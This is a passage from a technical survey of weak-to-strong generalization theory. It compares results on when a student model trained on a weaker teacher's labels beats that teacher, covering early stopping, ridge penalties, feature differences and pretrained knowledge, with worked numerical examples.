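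In a film review, the word "horrible" might be an easy pattern and sarcasm a hard one. The teacher can label a sarcastic review correctly if it also contains "horrible". From such reviews, the student can learn that sarcasm signals a negative opinion, and then correctly label sarcastic reviews that don't contain the word. Reviews with only the hard pattern are much less useful for training, because the teacher's labels for them are unreliable.

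Shin and colleagues turn this into a bound by assuming expansion between the correctly labelled overlap examples and the mislabelled hard-only ones. If ε is the teacher's error on the hard-only examples of a class, then

student error on hard-only examples ≤ hard-only disagreement + ε − 2cε · (1 − overlap disagreement − r),

where the overlap disagreement and r refer to the correctly labelled overlap examples. Suppose that the teacher is wrong on 40% of hard-only examples and c is 0.8. If the student disagrees with the teacher on 30% of the hard-only examples, and the overlap disagreement and r are both 5%, its error on hard-only examples is at most about 12%.

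The proportion of overlap examples in the data does not appear in the bound, but it matters through a separate, informal argument. Because hard-only labels are so noisy, the student has to learn the hard pattern from the overlap examples, so the number of these examples, not the size of the whole dataset, determines how well it can learn that pattern. Neither the bound nor the informal argument involves training time or the order in which the student learns the two patterns.

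Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. The datasets don't label examples as easy or hard, so they had to estimate which ones overlap. They treated examples on which the teacher had low confidence as hard-only, and counted the others as overlap if they closely resembled a hard-only example. They then varied the proportion of overlap examples in the student's training data from 0 to 100%.

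The student generally did better with more overlap. In some cases, it went from worse than its teacher to nearly matching a student trained on true labels. The account predicts this, but cleaner labels could explain part of the gain, because a higher proportion of overlap also means fewer hard-only examples with noisy labels.

Shin and colleagues avoided that problem in a synthetic experiment by keeping 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples in the training data and adding overlap examples five at a time. Most of the student's improvement was on hard-only test examples, where the teacher could only guess. With few overlap examples, the student did worse than its teacher even on easy-only examples because its training labels were noisy. As the overlap grew, the student caught up with the teacher on easy-only examples and overtook it on examples with both patterns.

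## Limited data, memorisation and learned features

Shin and colleagues explain how a student can learn a hard pattern from examples that also contain an easy one, but their account leaves out training time. Oh and colleagues analyse gradient descent on such data step by step. In their model, the number of weak labels determines whether the student needs to stop training early.

### Easy signals, hard signals and noise

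Each input has three patches in random order, like pieces of an image. Two hold signals that depend on the true label (+1 or −1), and the third holds random noise. Each class has one easy signal, which is always the same vector, and one hard signal, which is either a vector ν or its opposite, −ν. An input can contain two easy signals, two hard ones or one of each.

The teacher is linear, meaning it scores each patch with the same weights and adds up the three scores. Because it gives ν and −ν opposite scores, it can't use both as evidence for the same class. It is therefore right exactly half the time on inputs with only hard signals, whatever its weights. It learns the easy signals well enough to classify nearly all other inputs correctly, so its error rate is about p_h/2, where p_h is the share of inputs with only hard signals.

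The student passes its scores through ReLU units, so one unit can respond to ν and another to −ν, and both can count towards the same class. Two units per class are enough to classify every input correctly. Training updates only the student's first layer, whereas a random-feature network keeps that layer fixed, so the student has to learn its features from the teacher's +1 and −1 labels.

Each correctly labelled example with a hard signal pushes the student towards using that signal correctly, and each mislabelled one pushes it the other way. For example, a training set of 100 might contain 40 easy-only examples, 30 with both signals and 30 hard-only. Hard signals fill 90 patches, one in each both-signal example and two in each hard-only example. Nearly all the both-signal examples are labelled correctly, because the teacher can classify them by the easy signal, but half of the hard-only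 patches come with wrong labels. About 60 patches therefore push the right way and 30 the wrong way. If all pushes are equally strong, the student learns the hard signal and can classify the inputs that its teacher labels at chance. Without the both-signal examples, the correct and incorrect pushes would cancel.

### Scarce data and full training

The student can lower its training loss by learning the signals, which recur across examples, or by memorizing the noise patches, which each occur only once. When examples are few and the patches have many dimensions, memorization dominates. According to Oh and colleagues, this keeps each example's influence on training roughly equal, so the correctly labelled majority continues to outweigh the mislabelled examples even if the student trains to the end.

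They prove that such a student fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. How well it then does on new inputs depends on the quantity

Q = n · p_b² · ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴ · d),

where n is the number of weak labels, p_b the share of both-signal examples, ‖ν‖ the length of the hard signal, σ the size of the noise in each dimension and d the number of dimensions. If Q is above a certain constant, overfitting is benign, and the error on hard-only inputs shrinks exponentially as Q grows. If Q is below another constant, overfitting is harmful, and the total error is at least 0.12 · p_h. A hard signal of half the length requires 16 times as many weak labels.

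Benign overfitting is possible because the student fits the wrong labels through noise patches that never turn up again. Early stopping is then unnecessary.

The theorem on harmful overfitting rules out a nearly perfect student, but not one that is more accurate than its teacher. The teacher's error is about 0.5 · p_h, so a student with an error of 0.12 · p_h, which the theorem allows, would make about a quarter as many mistakes.

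### Abundant data and the early phase

With enough weak labels, the signals recur so often that the student learns them before it has memorized much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that in this case, with high probability, there is a point early in training when the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those the teacher mislabeled, and has close to zero error on new inputs.

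The theorem covers only this early time. When Oh and colleagues continued training in simulations, test accuracy often fell to the teacher's level or below. They explain this informally through the logistic loss, under which an example changes the student less the better the student already fits its label. If the student's output favours the label by z, the example's contribution to the update is scaled by 1/(1 + e^z).

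In the 100 examples above, every push has strength ½ at the start, when the student's output is near zero. The 60 correctly labelled patches push with a total strength of 30, and the 30 mislabelled ones with 15. Suppose the student later favours the true label by 3 on every example. Each correct label now pushes with strength 0.05 and each wrong one with 0.95, so the totals are about 3 and 29. Because the mislabelled examples now have the larger total, further training makes the student unlearn the hard signal.

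This argument shows the direction of training at one moment, but not where training ends. The student could in principle keep the hard signals and fit the wrong labels through the noise, as it does when data are scarce. Oh and colleagues leave it as an open problem to prove that gradient descent fails to find this solution. The copying argument doesn't prove this either, because it requires population training. Early stopping is therefore provably sufficient with abundant data, but the evidence that full training fails comes from simulations.

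### Simulations and a modified MNIST

Oh and colleagues simulated the model in 2,000 dimensions, with the same mix of examples as in the illustration above. The teacher trained on 5,000 true labels and reached 0.851 accuracy, about the best a linear model can do with this mix. Students then trained on three different numbers of weak labels.

| Weak labels | Q | Early in training | After full training |
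|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Training accuracy rises faster than test accuracy | Test accuracy close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 14 | Training accuracy rises faster than test accuracy | Test accuracy above the teacher's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Test accuracy is nearly perfect, while training accuracy is close to the teacher's | Training accuracy has risen and test accuracy has fallen |

All three outcomes appear in the expected order, but the runs don't meet the conditions of the theorems. With these settings, the scarce-data theorem could apply to at most about 114 weak labels, so the run with 2,000 is well outside its range. The proofs also require both-signal examples to be much more common than hard-only ones, but here the two are equally common. The simulations therefore suggest that the pattern holds beyond the conditions covered by the proofs, but they don't test the theorems' boundaries.

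A second experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Oh and colleagues made the digits 4 to 9 very dark, to serve as hard signals, and replaced the border of each image with random noise. Each input was a pair of digits that were both even or both odd, and the task was to determine which. The teacher was a small network with one hidden layer, trained on 500 examples, and the student was a larger convolutional network. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

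| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 (0.45) | 84.62 (3.95) | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 (0.13) | 88.34 (1.28) | 2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 (1.50) | 88.46 (2.85) | 2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 (0.52) | 87.44 (2.73) | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 (1.39) | 86.55 (1.22) | 0.69 |

The average gain rises and then falls, which fits the theory. But the gain is larger than the standard deviation of the student's accuracy only with 1,000 labels, so the later decline could be chance. The table also has no early-stopped students, so we can't tell whether stopping early would have preserved the gain with 2,500 labels.

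### Random label noise and a teacher's systematic errors

Work on label noise had already identified an early phase of training in which a network ignores wrong labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) studies a wide enough network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss on inputs that form K tight clusters. All inputs in a cluster have the same true label, but up to a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster have been changed.

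Li and colleagues prove that within on the order of K steps, the network predicts the true label of every input, including those whose labels were changed. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the proof allows ρ up to a quarter. In an experiment on MNIST, they replaced half of the training labels with random digits. With early stopping, the network still predicted nearly all of the original labels, but after much longer training it fitted the random ones.

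They also prove that fitting the wrong labels moves the network's weights far from their starting point. If two inputs are a distance ε apart but have different labels, the network has to turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output. This requires the weights to move a distance of at least order 1/ε, whereas with early stopping they move only about √K.

The mechanism is the same kind of filter as in random-feature networks. The network learns the average label of each cluster quickly and the differences between labels within a cluster slowly. If a share ρ of the labels in a cluster have the wrong sign, the average label moves from 1 to 1 − 2ρ. The squared error in the average is then 4ρ², out of a total squared error of 4ρ. With ρ = 0.1, only a tenth of the error is in the average, which the network learns quickly, and early stopping prevents it from learning most of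 the rest.

The theorem requires the wrong labels to be a small minority in every cluster, but they need not be random. A weak teacher can violate this condition even when its overall error rate is low. Suppose there are ten clusters of equal size, and the teacher mislabels every input in one and none in the others. Its error rate is again 10%, but all of the error is now in a fast direction. The same training data could have come from a perfect teacher on a task where that cluster has the opposite label. The theorem applies to that task too, so it guarantees that the early-stopped student learns the wrong label for that cluster.

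In Oh and colleagues' model, the teacher's errors are systematic, but on hard-only inputs they depend largely on the noise patch. Wrong labels are therefore spread almost randomly among inputs with the same hard signal. Half of the hard-only labels are wrong, so these examples alone don't give the student a correct majority to learn from. The examples with both signals provide that majority. If the teacher had mislabelled every input with a given hard signal, neither early stopping nor more data would have helped the student learn it.

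### Fitting every weak label with better features

Full training can also succeed when nearly half of the teacher's labels are wrong. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies linear classifiers on fixed features, where a single feature determines the true label. The student's features include all of the teacher's, so it can represent the teacher exactly. It fits every weak label using the smallest weights that do so, which is the solution that gradient descent from zero converges to.

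The theorem describes the models' sizes as powers of n, the number of true labels that the teacher trains on. The student has n^p features. A favoured group of n^r features, including the one that determines the label, receives a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance. The teacher's features follow the same pattern with its own exponents, p_w, r_w and q_w. The student trains on n^u weak labels. As n grows, its error goes to zero if

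u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)),

and to one half if u is below this threshold.

For example, let the student's p, q and r be 2.3, 0.9 and 0.8, and let the teacher's be 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4. The teacher's accuracy then tends to 50%, and the student's would too if it trained on the n true labels. But the threshold is u = 1.4, so n^1.5 weak labels are enough for the student's accuracy to tend to 100%. With 10,000 true labels, that would be a million weak ones, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem is about the limit of large n.

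A teacher that is barely better than guessing still puts a little weight on the true feature, along with a lot of error spread over other features. In the student's representation, the true feature has more variance than most of those errors, and a solution with small weights relies mainly on high-variance features. Wu and Sahai write the student's output as R times the true feature plus independent noise of variance 1. Its accuracy is ½ + arctan(R)/π, which is 75% for R = 1 and 97% for R = 10. Above the threshold, R grows without limit.

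The result also requires a limited number of weak labels. In the example, the theorem covers u only up to 1.7, which keeps the labels far fewer than the features. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its teacher once labels far outnumber features. They also expect imitation with fewer labels if the teacher's errors lie in features to which the student gives intermediate variance, but they don't prove either claim. In their simulations with 50 true labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels instead of jumping sharply as in the theorem.

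Better features are not essential for this kind of gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi derive an approximate formula for the error of a fully trained student that has the same features as its teacher. The two-direction example is too small for the student to benefit, because fitting one weak label gives it an average error of 0.44 and two labels determine the teacher completely.

The result changes if the teacher's mistake is spread over 1,000 slow directions instead of one. Suppose each has an eigenvalue of 0.01, and the teacher's total error is still 0.10. The formula then gives these errors for a student trained to convergence:

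| Weak labels | 10 | 50 | 150 | 500 | 1,001 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student error | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

With 10 labels, the student learns too little of the target, while with 150 it learns most of the target but only a small part of the mistake. Adding labels thus has the same effect as training longer did before. Limiting the number of labels separates the target from the mistake less well than early stopping, which lowers the error to 0.0106 when labels are unlimited.

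The numbers of weak labels that let a student beat its teacher need not form a single range. In one of Zeinalpour and Najafi's simulations, with 400 features and noisy true labels, the student beat its teacher with 1 or 2 weak labels, did worse than the teacher with 3 to 29, and beat it again with 30 or more.

### Keeping pretrained features

Besides protecting the student from the teacher's mistakes, early stopping might preserve knowledge that the student has from pretraining and the teacher lacks. In a linear student, longer training can destroy such knowledge. For example, we can add a third direction to the two-direction case, with an eigenvalue of 0.01 and a target coefficient of 0.5. The student starts at this correct value, while the teacher's coefficient is zero. After training for time t, the student's coefficient is 0.5 · exp(−0.01t), which is 0.48 at t = 5 and 0.003 at t = 500.

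*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies this question in a network that learns features. The network is a reward model, which scores replies to prompts. The true score is a sum of contributions from several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input space. The teacher has learned only the target task. The student has a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search for the target direction to an s-dimensional subspace, and the student trains on inputs that lie almost entirely in this subspace.

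Awano and Suzuki measure learning by alignment, the cosine of the angle between a neuron's direction and the true direction of a task. They first prove that after about s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithms, a fixed share of the target group's neurons have an alignment of at least 1 − ε with the target direction. But ε must be at least on the order of the teacher's own error, so the theorem does not prove that the student beats its teacher on the target task. They count the result as weak-to-strong generalization, in a looser sense than lower error on the true labels, because the student also keeps features for tasks that the teacher never learned.

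A second result covers those other features. When the same training run ends, every neuron in another task's group has kept its alignment with its own task, except for a loss of at most order

(initial overlap with the target subspace) + ε + χ/√s,

again ignoring logarithms. The overlap is the squared length of the neuron's component in the target subspace. The factor χ is the number of target neurons divided by the number of neurons for the other task, times the other task's weight in the reward divided by the target's. The proof requires χ to be small, so the other task needs many more neurons than the target, a much smaller weight, or some of both.

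Awano and Suzuki call this result "a theoretical justification for early stopping", but it guarantees only that the features survive until the chosen stopping time. It doesn't show that further training would damage them. The proof gives an upper limit on how far the neurons can drift by a given time. This limit eventually grows too large to guarantee that the features survive, but it doesn't show that the neurons drift at all. The linear example doesn't settle the question for their network either, because their training loss has no term that penalizes output the teacher lacks.

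Their simulation shows no such damage. Over 10,000 steps with s = 128, the target neurons that met the theorem's starting conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95, and the other task's neurons stayed near 1.0.

Forgetting provably occurs in ordinary fine-tuning, where the student trains on true labels for the target task and the inputs come from the whole space. Neurons for tasks similar to the target turn towards the target direction no later than the target's own neurons learn it. Early stopping would not solve this problem, since a student that stopped before forgetting would not have learned the target task. The theorem also does not isolate an advantage of weak labels, because weak-to-strong training and ordinary fine-tuning differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels.

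These results concern the directions of the neurons, not the accuracy of the student's scores. Awano and Suzuki don't analyze how the output weights, which determine how much each neuron contributes, are trained. They point out that fitting these weights by ridge regression to the teacher's labels, which contain no information about other tasks, would drive the weights for those tasks towards zero, so the student would still have the features but no longer use them.

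## Which assumptions make early stopping necessary

The theories disagree about early stopping mainly because they make different assumptions. Four questions separate them:

- Can the student represent the teacher's errors?
- Does an exact copy of the teacher minimize the student's training loss?
- Does the student learn the errors later than the target?
- Does the student have unlimited weak labels?

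The answer to all four questions is yes for Medvedev and colleagues and for the two-direction example. In that example, the target is (1, 0), the teacher predicts (0.9, 0.3) with an error of 0.10, and the student learns the first direction a hundred times faster than the second. The fully trained student copies its teacher, so it has to stop early to do better. Changing one answer at a time shows which assumptions this conclusion depends on.

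### Learning the target last

Swapping the two learning speeds has the same effect as moving the target to the slow direction did before. The student learns the teacher's mistake first, and its error never falls below 0.10, so the student can't beat the teacher no matter when training stops.

A ridge penalty fails here too, because any method that shrinks the first coefficient by at least as large a fraction as the second gives an error above 0.10. Whether early stopping works therefore depends on the order of learning. The order doesn't affect the copying argument, because the fully trained student ends up at (0.9, 0.3) either way.

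### Penalizing large weights

With the original speeds, a ridge penalty can replace early stopping. With a penalty of 0.03, a fully trained student has an error of about 0.022, and with any penalty up to about 0.3, it beats its teacher. Stopping the student with the 0.03 penalty early, at about t = 8, would still lower its error a little, to 0.016.

A penalty can even help when all directions have the same eigenvalue, so that it can't separate the target from the errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear regression in which both models use the same features, all with equal variance. The teacher trains on noisy true labels and the student on the teacher's labels for new inputs, each with its own ridge penalty. The best penalty for the teacher is

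λ* = σ² · d/n,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, d the number of weights and n the number of true labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that, when d and both sample sizes are large, the student can beat its teacher only if the teacher's penalty is below λ*.

For example, with noise of variance 1 and four true labels per weight, λ* is 0.25. A teacher trained without a penalty has an error of 0.333. If the student has unlimited weak labels, a penalty of λ divides all of the teacher's coefficients by 1 + λ. Any λ between 0 and 1 lowers the error, and the best choice gives an error of 0.25. Early stopping at about t = 1.4 would shrink the coefficients by the same factor and give the same error. But a teacher with the best penalty would have had an error of 0.236, so regularizing the student only partly makes up for not penalizing the teacher.

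A student trained on fewer weak labels than it has weights also loses information about the target. Moniri and Hassani show that a gain over the teacher may then be impossible. Where a gain is possible, the penalty may have to lie between a lower and an upper limit.

This is compatible with the model of Medvedev and colleagues, in which the student beats an optimally trained teacher, because "optimal" means different things in the two models. Moniri and Hassani draw the target at random from a Gaussian distribution, so ridge regression with penalty λ* gives the best possible estimate from the teacher's data. The student receives no other information about the target, so it cannot improve on that estimate. In the model of Medvedev and colleagues, the teacher is only the best possible with its few units, and the wider student can represent better functions.

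A student with other information can beat even the best-tuned teacher. Moniri and Hassani model this with a penalty that is much weaker along one direction, which the student has learned in pretraining. The better this direction matches the target, the larger the student's advantage. If the correlation between the two is 0.89 and weak labels are unlimited, their formula gives the best student an error of about 0.17, compared with 0.236 for the tuned teacher.

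### Ridge regression and the rate of improvement

All of these gains are by a constant factor. In Wu and colleagues' random-feature ridge regression, the student's error can also fall faster than the teacher's as the number of true labels, n, grows, unless the teacher was already optimally tuned.

Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is k^(−2) and the target's squared coefficient in direction k is k^(−3). If a teacher fits the first K directions, the part of the target it misses adds error of order K^(−2), and label noise adds error of order K/n. The best K is about n^(1/3), which gives an error of order n^(−2/3). If the penalty is too weak, the teacher fits about n directions, and its error doesn't fall as n grows.

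A student can reduce the teacher's error if it has at least on the order of n weak labels, where n is the number of true labels, and a penalty that keeps only the first n^(1/3) directions. The teacher's noise in each direction is of order 1/n, so the noise passed on to the student is of order n^(1/3) · 1/n = n^(−2/3). With a million true labels, the student keeps about 100 directions and has an error of order 1/10,000, while the teacher's error stays of order 1.

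Wu and colleagues also find faster rates when the labels are clean and the teacher errs because it has too few units. In this setting, which is closer to the one Medvedev and colleagues study, the student must be wider than its teacher. In simulations with 20,000 dimensions, two of three students improved on the rate of such a teacher. The proof's approximation error is typically about n^(−1/2) for samples and networks of size n, which is too large to establish a rate as fast as n^(−2/3). The evidence for such a rate is the formula and its close match with simulations.

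In this theory, the penalty becomes irrelevant with unlimited weak labels, whereas in the two-direction example it still matters. The results differ because Wu and colleagues add the penalty to the sum of the squared errors, so its relative influence shrinks as labels accumulate. In the example, the penalty of 0.03 applies to the average squared error, so it keeps its influence however many labels there are.

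Wu and colleagues caution that their framework doesn't directly capture early stopping, although early stopping is known to be similar to ridge regression. Their results show that a penalty can do the filtering in place of early stopping, but not that the best stopping time would give the same rates.

Without a penalty, the labels have less influence on the rate. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) studies linear students that fit every label using the smallest possible weights. When such a student has fewer labels than weights, labels from a carefully chosen teacher can be more useful than the true labels. Fitting so few labels shrinks the student's coefficients, and a teacher can compensate for this if its leading coefficients are larger than the true ones and its trailing coefficients are smaller.

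But even the best possible teacher doesn't change the rate at which the student's error falls with more labels. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−2) and the target's squared contributions as i^(−1.5), the error falls as n^(−1/2) with either the teacher's labels or true ones, where n is now the number of labels the student trains on. This is because n roughly determines how many directions an unpenalized student can learn, and better labels can't recover the part of the target in the remaining directions.

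Wu and colleagues contrast their result with this one and attribute the difference to the penalty. The two papers also differ in what they compare the student with. Ildiz and colleagues compare it with the same student trained on true labels, not with its teacher, so their result doesn't rule out weak-to-strong generalization. In their image-classification experiment, a ResNet-50 beat each of the three small networks that taught it, but not a ResNet-50 trained on true labels.

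### Students with different features

A student that cannot represent its teacher's errors needs neither a penalty nor early stopping. In Charikar and colleagues' account, this inability comes from the student's class of functions. A difference between the two models' features can also cause it alone, even if both sets of features are good enough for the task.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the task of recognising a car's brand. The student might use the logo and the teacher the overall design. If the teacher learned from noisy labels, its mistakes depend on the design and are nearly unrelated to the logo, so they act like random noise for the student.

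In their model, the teacher's features span d_T dimensions and the student's d_S, with an overlap of d_both. The teacher trains on n true labels with noise of variance σ², and the student on N weak labels. For Gaussian features, the errors caused by the noise are

teacher: σ² · d_T / (n − d_T − 1)

student: σ² · [d_both + (d_S/N) · (d_T − d_both)] / (n − d_T − 1)

The student inherits all of the teacher's noise in the overlap, while the noise outside it is multiplied by d_S/N. With d_T = 200, d_S = 100 and N = 1,000 weak labels, the student has 14.5% of the teacher's noise error if the overlap is 10 and about half if the overlap is 90.

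More weak labels always help in this setting, unlike in the copying argument. The teacher's mistakes are still a fixed function of the input, but outside the overlap they are uncorrelated with every feature the student can use, so their effect on the student's weights averages out as the number of labels grows.

This advantage depends on noise being the main source of error. In simulations where the noise variance was only about as large as the error from imperfect features, the student could fail to beat its teacher. The theory also assumes that the student's features have exactly zero variance outside a small number of dimensions. Real features usually have a little variance in many more dimensions, so the student can represent some of the teacher's errors. Dong and colleagues prove a similar bound for that case, but it requires a well-chosen ridge penalty.

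In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) show that a student can fit its teacher's errors during training without repeating them on new inputs. They divide each model's features into a principal part, which can be estimated reliably from a sample, and a remainder. The student repeats an error on new inputs only if it can express that error through its principal features.

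Their example closely matches the two-direction one. The true label is y, and ζ is independent noise of the same variance. The teacher's main feature is a mixture of the two, while the student's is y. Both also have many weak features that are pure noise. If y makes up 90% of the variance of the teacher's main feature, the teacher predicts 0.9y + 0.3ζ and has an error of 0.10. The student learns 0.9y through its main feature and memorizes the values of 0.3ζ through its noise features, so its training loss is nearly zero. The memorized values don't carry over to new inputs, where the student predicts 0.9y and has an error of only 0.01.

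Early stopping would make no important difference in this case, because the student has no feature that predicts ζ. It can match the teacher on the training examples but not on new inputs. Even with unlimited weak labels, the student would not copy the teacher, because it could no longer memorize ζ and would still end at 0.9y.

Xue and colleagues also measured how much the student's principal features cover what the teacher's miss. Across 150 small transformers and 52 language models, this overlap correlated strongly with the student's error. The measure contains a tuned constant for all forms of regularization, including early stopping, so the experiments can't show whether students needed to stop early.

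### Limited labels or limited width

Zeinalpour and Najafi test the remaining assumption in the linear model of Medvedev and colleagues. Their student again trains fully without a penalty, but now has finite numbers of both weak labels and units. The student copies its teacher exactly if both numbers exceed the number of input coordinates, but can outperform the teacher if either is smaller.

Whichever is scarcer, labels or student units, controls the filtering. When labels are scarcer, the student outperforms its teacher only within a limited range of label counts, and too many labels remove the gain. When units are scarcer, the student has to be wide enough to learn the target, and extra labels only make its estimates more precise. So even in this model, early stopping is necessary only because labels and student units are both unlimited.

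Limited labels don't always help. If all features have equal variance and the student has a share q of the labels it would need to determine the teacher's weights, its average error is

L_ST = q · L_TE + (1 − q).

This is below L_TE only if the teacher is worse than predicting zero. The student can therefore outperform a teacher that is better than predicting zero only if the variances are unequal. Zeinalpour and Najafi analyze the case where the i-th variance is i^(−α) and the teacher's training labels are noisy. If α is between 1 and 2, the student outperforms the teacher with any fixed fraction of the labels needed to copy it. If α is between 2 and about 2.4, the fraction has to exceed a threshold.

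The table places the main theories by the four questions. "Not only" means that other functions fit the weak labels equally well.

| Theory | Can represent the errors | Copying minimizes the loss | Learns errors after the target | Unlimited labels | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Necessary |
| Charikar and colleagues | Not all | No | Irrelevant | Optional | Unnecessary |
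| Lang and colleagues | Not if robust | Not if robust | Irrelevant | Optional | Unnecessary |
| Moniri and Hassani, equal penalties on all directions | Yes | No | No | No | Unnecessary |
| Wu and colleagues, ridge regression | If wide enough | No | Yes | No | Unnecessary |
| Dong and colleagues | Only in the overlap | No | Irrelevant | No | Unnecessary |
| Xue and colleagues, example above | Only on training inputs | Not only | Irrelevant | No | Unnecessary |
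| Zeinalpour and Najafi | Yes | Not only | Mostly | No | Unnecessary |
| Oh and colleagues, scarce data | Yes | Not only | No | No | Unnecessary |
| Oh and colleagues, abundant data | Yes | Not only | Yes | No | Often needed in simulations |

### Pretrained knowledge and better labels

Most of these students start from zero. If a student instead starts with pretrained knowledge, stopping early is a compromise between that knowledge and the teacher's labels.

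Moniri and Hassani analyze a two-layer student network that already represents a direction too hard for the teacher to learn. They prove that after one gradient step on weak labels, the student learns the teacher's easier direction and retains the hard one. They consider this consistent with the finding that early stopping is required. But the theorem covers only one step, so although it shows that very short training can work, it doesn't establish that longer training fails.

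Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about the compromise. They treat the pretrained model as a mixture of several concepts, of which only one is the target. Training on weak labels pulls the student towards the teacher, while a penalty of strength η pulls it back towards the mixture. The penalty stands in for the fact that fine-tuning changes only some of the weights and lasts for a limited number of epochs. If the teacher is biased, the student's error is at least

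[ε_T² + η² · ε_P² + η · (1 − a)(1 − b)] / (1 + η)²,

where ε_T² and ε_P² are the squared biases of the teacher and the pretrained model, a is the target's share of the mixture, and b measures how well the teacher matches the target. If both models are biased, no value of η brings the error to zero.

This doesn't rule out a gain over the teacher. We can see this by adding a third direction to the example and letting the second stand for an unwanted concept. The target is (1, 0, 0), the pretrained model is (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the teacher is (0.9, 0, 0.3). Their errors are 0.08 and 0.10. A student halfway between them is (0.85, 0.1, 0.15), with an error of 0.055, lower than either. But even the best compromise has an error of 0.054, because it mixes two wrong answers.

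Somerstep and colleagues therefore propose improving the labels instead of shortening the training. They put some of the weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt and have it relabel the remaining inputs. The strong model then trains on these new labels. In one demonstration, the task was to answer questions like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon 7B, used the right style but named the wrong actor as the star of a film. The strong model, GPT-3.5, was given other weakly labelled answers as examples. It kept the style and named the right actor.

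In the theory, the examples in the prompt only have to show which concept the teacher is trying to convey. In the three-direction example, the teacher's squared distance is 0.10 from the target and 1.90 from the unwanted concept. For inputs of unit variance, each example typically makes the unwanted concept about six times less likely relative to the target. After a few examples, the strong model labels almost entirely by the target concept. A student can then fit the new labels fully because they don't carry the teacher's bias.

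This account assumes that language models weigh examples as independent evidence, as a Bayesian statistician would, which Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. The target also has to be among the concepts the strong model learned in pretraining. If it isn't, the new labels will follow whichever known concept best fits the teacher's answers, and changing how long the model trains on them won't teach it the target.

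## What the theories predict about stronger students

Somerstep and colleagues' relabelling works only if the strong model already knows the target concept, so it matters what exactly makes a student strong. The theories give the student four different advantages over its teacher:

- Width: it has more units of the same kind.
- Expressiveness: it can represent a larger set of functions.
- Representation: its features separate the target from the teacher's errors better.
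- Pretrained start: training begins from predictions that are already partly right.

These advantages have different effects on early stopping. The table assumes plentiful weak labels, and "proved" means proved within a particular model.

| Advantage | Gain at the best stopping time | Gain after full training | Need to stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Levels off (proved in the limit, inferred for finite widths) | Disappears (proved for linear networks) | Increases (inferred) |
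| Expressiveness | Grows if the student can now represent the target (proved in some models) | Falls once the student can represent more than the target (proved for linear classes) | Increases (inferred) |
| Representation | Grows (inferred from upper bounds), but only up to a limit (proved) | None if the student can still represent the errors (proved) | Remains unless the features exclude the errors (proved) |
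| Pretrained start | Has no general limit (proved by example) | None if the student can copy its teacher (proved for linear students) | Remains (inferred) |

### Wider students

As a random-feature student gets wider, its kernel approaches the average over all possible units. Beyond some width, extra units barely change what the student learns or how fast, so the student's gain at the best stopping time levels off. Medvedev and colleagues prove their results for the infinite-width limit and state that the results extend to wide enough finite students, but don't give the required width.

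A fully trained student's width also determines whether it can copy its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated a linear network with 400 input coordinates, 20 of which carry the target. The teacher had 16 units and the student trained on 200 weak labels. According to their formulas, the student beats its teacher with 26 to 94 units, loses to it with 95 to 430, and beats it again with more than 430. Near 200 units, the student can barely fit the 200 labels, which makes its weights and errors very large. Above 430 units, the limited number of labels keeps the student from copying its teacher. The simulations followed the formulas closely except near 200 units, where results varied a lot between runs.

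With unlimited labels, the same formulas predict a gain for any student width between 24 and 400 units. Above 400 units, the student becomes a copy of its teacher, so there is no gain. The student also needs more units than its teacher to gain anything in this model.

Xu and colleagues find that width makes a gain more certain, but not necessarily larger. In their ridge-regression example, a very wide student is guaranteed a gain equal to its misfit, which falls towards a positive minimum as the student gets wider. Their proof shows only that the misfit falls to this minimum, though they conclude that the gain does too. The gain and the misfit can differ for narrower students, for which the extra term in the bound is not zero.

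### More expressive students

A fully trained linear student with unlimited labels copies the teacher's coefficient T_k in every eigendirection it can represent, so its squared error there is (T_k − f_k)², where f_k is the true coefficient. In a direction it cannot represent, its coefficient is zero and its squared error is f_k². Making the student expressive enough to represent another direction therefore helps only if the teacher's coefficient is closer to the truth than zero is.

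In the two-direction example, where the target is (1, 0) and the teacher predicts (0.9, 0.3), adding the first direction reduces the student's error from 1 to 0.01, and adding the second raises it to 0.10. Early stopping avoids almost all of this increase.

An expressive student can use information that its teacher cannot, such as the hard signals in the model of Oh and colleagues, but it can also fit the teacher's wrong labels.

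### Better features

A student that can represent more of its teacher's errors can lose more accuracy if trained fully, but one with better features can learn the target long before it learns those errors. A stronger model often has both properties, so its gain over the teacher can be larger at the best stopping time and still vanish at convergence.

In the two-direction example, full training ends at an error of 0.10 whatever the second eigenvalue is. That is 1.3 times the error at the best stopping time when the eigenvalue is 0.5, and more than 9 times when it is 0.01. But better features also make the stopping time easier to choose, because the student has longer to learn the target before the teacher's mistake becomes important.

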